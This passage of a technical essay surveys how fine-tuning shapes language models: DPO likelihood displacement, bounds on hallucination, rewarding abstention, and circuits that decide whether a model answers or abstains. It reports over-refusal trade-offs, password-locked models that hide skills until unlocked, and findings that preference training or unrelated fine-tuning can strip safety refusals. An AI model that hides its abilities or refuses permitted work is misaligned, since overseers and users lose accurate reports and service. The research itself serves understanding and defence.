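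Changing the behaviour reduced the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 15 to 0.5 per cent. It also increased refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 per cent. Changing the descriptions made them much better at predicting refusals. When another model used them to write requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent.

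Some of this improvement did not require comparing rules with behaviour. On the test of predicted refusals, a model trained only to give replies that a judge approved of did slightly better than one trained to follow its own stated rules. Without safeguards against vague rules, models trained for consistency often described their policy as "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict but does not help predict what they will do. Pres and colleagues did not test adversarial requests. They expect the method to miss rare behaviours because it can only compare replies that appear during training.

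Fine-tuning seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities, at least when training is short. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared four methods of training five models against sycophancy and adversarial prompts. Average accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and factual questions stayed close to its starting level.

Fine-tuning for another purpose can introduce contradictions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves when asked the same question repeatedly. Adding more detailed reasoning to the training examples reduced the spread of the answers by 0.16 to 0.33 nats in three such models. (A nat is a unit of entropy. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that divides evenly between two answers scores 0.69.) The three models were still less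 consistent than before the narrow fine-tuning.

### How far a reward can lower a probability

A developer who rewards coherent replies usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty limits how unlikely an incoherent reply can become. Let p be a reply's probability in the starting model and q its probability after training. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

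average reward − β × KL divergence between q and p

At the best solution, it must be impossible to improve this total by moving a little probability from one reply to another. That is the case only if reward − β × log(q/p) has the same value for every reply. Solving for q gives the formula from Lambert's book:

q = p × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

To compare a bad reply with a good one, divide the formula for the first by the formula for the second. Z cancels, which leaves

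new odds = old odds × exp((reward of bad reply − reward of good reply) / β)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they differ by at most 1. With β = 0.1, the odds of a bad reply can therefore fall by a factor of at most e^10, or about 22,000. A bad reply that starts with a probability of 1 per cent ends with a probability of at least about 1 in 2.2 million.

The largest possible reduction is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. A second round of training that uses the result of the first as its new starting point can multiply the reductions, so two rounds at β = 0.1 could also reach 485 million.

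The bound no longer applies if the rewards have no fixed range, and many reward models can give scores of any size. It also fails if the developer drops the penalty. Without the penalty, the best solution gives all the probability to the highest-scoring replies. A softmax can only approach this solution, so the length and details of training determine how much probability remains on the other replies.

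Replacing the KL divergence with another measure can also change the result. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) work out which measures guarantee that the best solution gives every reply a nonzero probability. The KL divergence does, because the penalty per unit of further reduction in a reply's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If a measure keeps this penalty bounded, the best solution can give a reply a probability of exactly zero.

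Even with the penalty, real training may miss the best solution because it stops early or because changes meant for one prompt affect another. The bound also gives only the minimum probability of a bad reply under the best solution, so a bad reply may remain more likely than that.

### Where the lost probability goes

DPO can make both replies in a pair less likely, because its loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the preferred reply has a probability of 0.30, the rejected reply 0.20 and all other text 0.50. The table shows two possible results of training.

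| | Preferred | Rejected | Other text | Preferred ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Result 1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 15 |
| Result 2 | 0.469 | 0.031 | 0.50 | 15 |

DPO's loss is the same for both results because the ratio has improved tenfold in each, but in the first result the preferred reply has become half as likely.

Lambert calls this effect preference displacement, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement. Their paper, *Unintentional Unalignment*, describes it as benign when the probability goes to replies that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected replies both lost probability on test data as well as training data.

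Razin and colleagues showed that training a model to prefer an answer can make that answer less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, while "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes" became more likely.

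This happens because a model calculates its scores from lists of numbers, and training on this pair moves the text's list towards the difference between the lists for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words have in common, such as their negative meaning, cancels out.

In this invented example, each list has only two numbers. "No" has the list (−1, 1), "Never" has (−1, −1) and "Yes" has (1, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2). Adding this to the text's list raises the score of "No" by 2 and that of "Yes" by 4, and lowers the score of "Never" by 2. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", they become about 0.70, 0.0015 and 0.30. "No" has gone from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to more than 400 times, but "Yes" has gained the most.

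The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had models write two replies to each unsafe request, then trained them to prefer refusals. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs both replies were refusals, so the models were often learning to prefer one refusal to another. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

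Probability taken away from some outputs can also shift to incoherent text. The unlearned biology model in the previous section often wrote gibberish, and pruning parts of a network can make a model produce degenerate text.

One remedy is to choose the pairs more carefully. Razin and colleagues scored how similar the two replies in each pair look inside the network and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than another common remedy, which adds the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred reply. But filtering discards a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping the difficult pairs and reports that its method, MixDPO, outperformed two earlier changes to the loss, including the added imitation loss.

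Pipano and colleagues trace displacement to the penalty in DPO. They prove that the DPO loss also solves a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the replies in the training data. For each reply, the KL divergence adds a term t × log t, weighted by the reply's starting probability, where t is its new probability divided by its starting probability. This term is lowest when t is about 0.37. When other replies are not penalized and at least one of them has as high a reward, the best solution reduces both replies in the pair to 37 per cent of their starting probability or less.

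Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces the penalty with (log t)²/2, which is lowest when a reply keeps its original probability. They compared it with DPO by training Llama 3 8B to summarise Reddit posts. Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. With DPO, 99.6 per cent of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2 per cent with SquaredPO. After four passes, a judge preferred DPO's summaries to the starting model's 34.7 per cent of the time, and SquaredPO's 51.0 per cent of the time. SquaredPO therefore avoided most of the damage from long training, but its summaries were hardly better than the starting model's.

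A more direct solution is to penalise changes in the combined probability of the two replies. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add the term

λ × (log(new total / old total))²

In the table's first result, the pair's total falls from 0.50 to 0.16, which adds 1.3λ to the loss. In the second, the total stays at 0.50 and nothing is added, so training now favours the second result, in which the preferred reply gains.

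Im and colleagues also found that a few tokens caused much of the displacement. Under DPO, the probability of most tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's replies changed by a factor of 12 or less, but the token that fell furthest in each reply typically became about 22,000 times less likely. Their penalty mainly reduced these extreme falls. It also raised reply-quality scores by more than 20 per cent and general benchmark scores by more than 9 per cent, both in relative terms.

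In practice, they calculate the totals from average probabilities per token, because the probability of a long reply is extremely small and sensitive to its length. The real total can therefore still change. Even if the two replies keep their combined probability of 0.50, the penalty does not control how the other 0.50 is divided among good paraphrases, contradictions and broken text.

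## Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

A model trained to avoid some contradictions can learn to avoid others, because coherence follows patterns. Many facts don't follow a pattern. For example, learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model guess the next person's. If that date was never in its training data, further training on other birthdays can at best get the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong date.

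### Errors with and without a pattern

Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why large models still hallucinate even though they rarely misspell words. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares the two kinds of error to two ways of labelling photographs of pets. Given millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the animals apart. If the labels are the pets' birthdays, any program will keep making mistakes, because nothing in a photograph indicates the date. Learning to spell is like the first task, and learning rarely mentioned facts is like the second.

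Some errors occur because a model's design is poorly suited to a pattern in the text. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong. Models that use the whole sentence as context don't have this problem.

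In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Such models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out before answering and correctly counted one D. Neither this error nor the trigram model's had to be replaced with "I don't know", because a better model could work out the right answer.

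### A lower limit on errors

Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors even if the training data contains none. They compare writing text with a task that sounds easier, judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. In the judging test, half the texts are drawn from V according to the training distribution, and half are drawn uniformly at random from E.

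Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and otherwise rejects it. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it writes. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong replies than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.005.

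The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts the judge accepts and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up. Similarly, a basic check on a weather forecaster compares the average forecast chance of rain with the share of days on which it rained.

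The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it more than twice as often as it appears there.

If the judge rejects valid texts, let s be their share of the training distribution. They then make up s/2 of the test. The model's total probability for all rejected texts differs from s by at most δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because the model gives each rejected text a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors must therefore account for at least s − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

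Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions with a date, but the model has no information about one person and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so err_iiv is 0.5. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound then implies an error rate of at least 99.5 per cent, and the model's actual error rate is 99.7 per cent.

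### Birthdays that appear once

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, applies the argument to a whole collection of facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

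The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many birthdays it never saw. Alan Turing devised this estimate. If a fifth of the observations in a sample occur only once, about a fifth of further observations will probably be new. A model that gives a date for a birthday it has never seen will almost always be wrong.

The full result holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

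err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that are one-offs, not counting those that answer "I don't know", N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With sr at 20 per cent and a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is about 18 per cent for 100 million examples and 8 per cent for a million. For 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above sr, so the minimum can't be raised much for large training sets.

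Country capitals appear many times in the training data, so sr is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound does not explain why language models have often invented references to books and articles, since real references tend to be repeated on authors' websites, in CVs and in other publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. If so, these errors are more like miscounting letters than guessing unknown birthdays, and a better model could correct them.

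### How a model can avoid the bound

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it doesn't contradict the bound, because it is badly calibrated. Suppose the training text answers 90 per cent of birthday questions with the right date and the rest with "I don't know". The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 1 instead of the training text's 0.1, so δ is 0.9. The judge rejects every true date, which makes err_iiv 0.45. The bound is then 2 × 0.45 − 0.005 − 0.9, which is below zero.

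Pretraining steers models away from this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pretraining loss as the probabilities of all the accepted texts are multiplied by a common factor and the total is rescaled to one. If δ is not zero, a small change of this kind lowers the loss, so training should make δ small. Fine-tuning has other objectives and does not need to keep δ small. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have not been fine-tuned. They also point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid hallucination by saying "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with them.

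Some of the bound's assumptions are questionable even for pretrained models. The result about one-offs assumes that each fact is drawn at random, independently of the others, but many real facts are partly predictable. The models in the unlearning experiments guessed the genres of authors they had never read about, and a model that guesses well makes fewer errors than the formula's minimum.

The general bound is also useful only when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. A true-or-false question with "I don't know" allowed has two valid answers and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| is 2 and the bound is never above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions. They also assume that the training data contains no errors and that users ask the same kinds of question as appear in it, though they expect more errors otherwise. Their method counts a biography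 with one false statement as a single error, the same as a biography with ten.

The bound is also limited to text sampled from the model's full output distribution. In the example above, a calibrated model asked about an unknown person outputs "I don't know" with probability 0.1 and each date with probability 0.0025. A decoder that always chose the most probable reply would output "I don't know" for unknown people and the right date for known ones. The bound therefore doesn't rule out a calibrated model that makes no errors under such a decoder. This approach would fail if admissions of ignorance were rare in the training text, because one of the dates would then be the most probable reply.

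### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

This is more than 0, the score for abstaining, only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The model should therefore answer when its confidence is above 50 per cent for λ = 1, 75 per cent for λ = 3 and 90 per cent for λ = 9. At λ = 0 it should always answer, because even a wild guess might be right. Most benchmarks use λ = 0. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave only partial credit.

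OpenAI's post shows how much such scoring can hide. It compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini does slightly better than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It answered about twice as many questions, but this raised its share of correct answers by 2 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 49. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher.

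The rule for answering works only as well as the model estimates its own confidence. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told them how they would be scored. The models abstained more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

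*Honesty over Accuracy* found even less response to instructions. It tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, telling them they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of questions, even though they got more than 10 per cent wrong. In both studies, the models answered too often. The studies used different models and questions, which may explain why their results differ on whether a stated penalty has any effect.

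### Training with three rewards

*Honesty over Accuracy* calls training with these three scores Reinforced Hesitation. The researchers first tried it by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. They trained a separate version of the model for each penalty. Without a penalty, the model solved about 84 per cent of the test puzzles, got about 15 per cent wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5 per cent and abstained on 19.5 per cent. The remaining 3 per cent of its replies were wrong or badly formatted.

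Versions of the model with moderate penalties abstained far more often on hard puzzles (60 to 95 per cent) than on easy ones (5 to 10 per cent). About 80 steps into training, the version with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97 per cent of easy puzzles. By step 300 this had fallen to 10 per cent, while it still abstained on more than 95 per cent of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle. One likely reason is that training has no effect once every sampled reply earns the same reward.

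The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The table shows results for three of the penalties. The last column includes a few badly formatted replies, and some figures are calculated from others in the paper.

| Penalty | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

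A penalty of 1 prevented about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost. Raising it from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers for each further wrong one it prevented. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, but not for a student checking homework.

A single model that can adjust to any penalty would be more convenient, so the researchers tried to train one by varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

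Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r. An answer with probability p of being right then earns 2p − 1 on average, which is more than the model earns by abstaining if p is above (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on about 8,000 questions from medical entrance exams, each with four answers and an "I don't know" option. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

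| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Qwen | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The threshold explains much of this table. At r = −0.5, a model needs only 25 per cent confidence to answer, and a random guess among four options is right that often, so it has no reason to abstain. At r = 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training, when it had to answer every question, it was right on 46.8 per cent, for an average score of −0.06. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it did best to abstain on everything, for 0.3 each time. Qwen was right on 67.5 per cent, for an average of 0.35, so it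 could still score slightly more by answering everything than by always abstaining.

At r = 0.3, Qwen lost 17.4 percentage points of correct answers and 17.0 points of wrong ones, so about half of its new abstentions replaced correct answers. If it had abstained at random, about 70 per cent would have replaced correct answers, so it had some ability to distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones, but not much. The test had only about 100 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points.

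Granite's results on open-ended mathematics questions show the difference between correcting errors and abstaining. Before training, its answer was almost never "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Training with r = −0.25 still reduced its wrong answers from 54 to 34 per cent, because its correct answers rose from 46 to 66 per cent.

To encourage abstention, Jha and colleagues trained another version on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer to a random 30 per cent of questions, then applied reinforcement learning. This version would look better than the one that never abstained if only wrong answers were compared, since it gave 26 per cent rather than 34 per cent. But it also gave fewer correct answers, 35 per cent rather than 66 per cent.

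### Right answers behind an abstention

A model that says "I don't know" can sometimes give the correct answer when asked again. *Honesty over Accuracy* took the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 and repeated each question until the model answered, up to 64 times. Abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 per cent, and correct answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent. About four in five of the replaced abstentions became correct answers. Repeated sampling therefore recovered answers that training had suppressed. The first abstention wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, since the model may solve a puzzle on one attempt and get stuck on another.

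A change of instructions can have a similar effect. With no scoring rule in the SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37 per cent of questions correctly and 30 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 33 per cent. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess because mistakes carried no penalty, its accuracy rose to 46 per cent. If it then answered everything, its extra guesses were right about a quarter of the time. Abstaining was sensible at a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, but it still hid some of the model's knowledge. The more cautious of OpenAI's two small models also overtook o4-mini in accuracy under explicit scoring rules.

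Suppressed falsehoods come back in the same way. Three quarters of Claude Opus 4.5's extra guesses would have been wrong. The same could happen with Method B from the first section.

Abstention also loses correct answers when developers impose it from outside the model. Kalai and colleagues had each of the four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The wrong-answer figures below are each model's accuracy minus its score at a penalty of 1.

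| Model | Correct: before | After | Wrong: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, but the ratio varied. GPT-5 avoided about four wrong answers for each correct one it lost, and Gemini 3 Pro avoided about two. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

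### How to read AA-Omniscience

The AA-Omniscience benchmark reports accuracy and wrong answers separately. Its original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search tools, and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted.

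Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the replies that are not correct, rather than among all replies. A model with 60 per cent accuracy does not answer the other 40 per cent of questions correctly. If its hallucination rate is 50 per cent, half of those replies are wrong, which is 20 per cent of all questions. The other 20 per cent are abstentions or partial answers.

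A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that the answers a model does give are reliable, either. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49 per cent of all questions and Haiku on about 22 per cent. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered less often. Leaving partial answers aside, 58 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56 per cent of GPT-5's.

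The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A model that always abstained would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a harder version of the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, without the questions that most models could answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best main score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Argon is not among the top three on the main score, where third place is 46. It gives so few wrong answers that answering half of the questions correctly would have put it in the top three, so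 its accuracy must be below 50 per cent.

Fable 5.1's published main score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22 per cent of questions, a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59 per cent and wrong on about 5 per cent. Fable is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one, and Carbon is better if it is more than that.

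A model can have a low hallucination rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. On the earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, the lowest rate is 1 per cent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would have a rate of 0. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model with a little Māori has to estimate whether its answer would be right.

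Small models are not always cautious, though. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented names of microbes and allowed them to reply that the species was unknown. The small gpt-5-nano did best, inventing an answer for 0.5 per cent of the names, compared with 2.5 per cent for the larger gpt-5. The worst model, llama-3.2-3b-instruct, is also small and invented an answer for 92 per cent. Because "unknown" was always the correct reply, the test could not detect a model that would also give it for real microbes.

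## What refusal training changes inside the network

Training a model to say "I don't know" or "I can't help with that" might change only whether it answers or declines. The model would still work out the same answer as before, but some part of the network would block it from the output. Or the training might change how the model produces the answer, so that less of the answer remains in the network when the model refuses.

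The difference matters for Method B from the first section, which cut the probability of a wrong answer from 40 to 4 per cent by making the model say "I don't know". If Method B works through a gate, the probability returns to 40 per cent when the gate fails. A gate that failed on one prompt in ten would raise the average rate of wrong answers from 4 to 7.6 per cent. If training had weakened the wrong answer itself, a model that failed to abstain might give the correct answer or garbled text instead.

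### Looking for causes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-32B has 64. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the result. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers, and the final list determines the score for each possible next token.

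Researchers have several ways to find out what these components do, and each supports a different kind of conclusion about cause.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probing: training a small classifier to read information from the activations | The information is present | The model may not use it |
| Switching off a component | The output depends on the component | Many other components may be just as necessary |
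| Amplifying a component | The component can push the output in a certain direction | The network may behave differently at normal strength |
| Pruning: setting chosen parameters to zero | The behaviour needs those parameters | They may not be enough to produce it |
| Further training | The behaviour returns quickly | The training may have taught it again |

If switching off a component or pruning parameters stops a behavior, the removed part may not be what produced it. Removing a fuse likewise silences a radio, even though the fuse doesn't produce the sound.

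### The wrapper hypothesis

The idea of a gate is a special case of the wrapper hypothesis, which researchers proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, fine-tuning usually leaves the abilities a model gained in pretraining unchanged and adds a small transformation on top, the wrapper, that makes them appear to have changed.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model that can add numbers to answer "zero" to every addition problem. If the hypothesis is right, the model still does the addition, but a late step replaces the result with "zero". A probe could then read the correct sum from the activations, and pruning the late step or training on a few correct answers could make the model output correct sums again.

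The original experiments used small models and artificial tasks, which let the researchers control what a model learned before fine-tuning. Pruning and probing showed that the earlier abilities were usually still there. When the researchers trained the models on a new task where a hidden ability was useful, it returned after only a few training steps. They found similar evidence in small language models trained on simple stories. If safety training is also a wrapper around existing abilities, developers could remove it by accident when they fine-tune a model for something unrelated.

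The password-locked models described earlier are consistent with this, because a single example could often unlock a skill. But in both cases the researchers knew which ability to look for. Current models also receive much more fine-tuning, so results from small models can't establish how deeply it changes them.

### An early answer and a late abstention

Researchers now have evidence about abstention from ordinary fine-tuned models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that determine whether a model answers a question or abstains. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions from three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions with no definite answer, and SQuAD 2.0 includes questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, and the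 researchers used versions with one missing.

They measured each model's preference before it wrote anything:

margin = score of the best answering token − score of the best abstaining token

The margin is the highest logit of any answering token minus the highest logit of any abstaining token. An abstaining token is one that begins a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and every other token counts as answering. If the margin is positive, the most likely answering token is more likely than any abstaining token. On one question that had no answer, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of 3.25, so at temperature 1 the best answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6 per cent of cases.

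In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81 per cent of the time, averaged over the models and benchmarks. The networks therefore contained information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the margin wrongly favoured answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst, and wrongly favoured abstaining on 32 per cent of the answerable ones.

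To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP a scaling factor from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted only these factors, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once while also pushing every factor up and once while pushing every factor down. Most factors moved in whichever direction they were pushed, which means their components made little difference to the margin.

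The researchers classed a component as promoting an answer if its dial stayed up despite the downward pressure, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed down despite the upward pressure. The procedure switches off the components that favour abstaining because it rewards a wider gap between the two kinds of question, and a component that pushes towards abstention more strongly on answerable questions narrows this gap.

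Nguyen and colleagues call the two groups together the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains 5.2 per cent of the components in the median model. The components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network. For roughly the first 80 per cent of the layers, the contributions favoured an answer whether or not the model went on to abstain. They then shifted sharply towards abstention on the unanswerable questions that the model declined. On the unanswerable questions that it answered, they kept favouring an answer until about 90 per cent of the way through the network, and the later shift towards abstention was too small to change the outcome.

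Amplification experiments support this account. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to 3 reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Amplifying the answer-promoting components had the opposite effects, and at a factor of 10 it nearly eliminated needless abstentions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions even at a factor of 1,000, though amplification that strong puts the network far from its normal state.

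The results of switching components off fit this account less easily. As expected, switching off the abstention-promoting components changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (17.1 per cent) than the other way (7.8 per cent). But switching off the answer-promoting components also changed more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7 per cent) than the other way (3.4 per cent). Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answer-promoting components also help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and that this separation collapses without them. If so, the label "answer-promoting" describes only part of what they do, and the account of an early push followed by a late brake is a simplification.

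The circuit's separate components contain information that the network loses when it adds all the contributions together. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of the circuit's components to choose between answering and abstaining. It chose correctly 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the model's own margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. A similar classifier that used the same number of components from outside the circuit was right only about 69 per cent of the time.

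A model may start answering too readily partly because it recognises a name. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found circuits for recognising known entities, such as people or places, and traced some hallucinations to these circuits misfiring. For example, a model could treat a person's name as familiar and begin to answer a question about their birthday without knowing the date.

For Method B, these results suggest that abstention can prevail only narrowly over an answer that the network has already begun to favour. A small change in the prompt could then make the model answer instead. But the experiments do not cover wrong answers to questions that the model could have answered correctly, such as what the capital of Australia is. They also examine models only after fine-tuning. To find out what the training changed, researchers would have to compare the circuit before and after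 it, for instance in a model trained with separate rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### A gate for safety refusals

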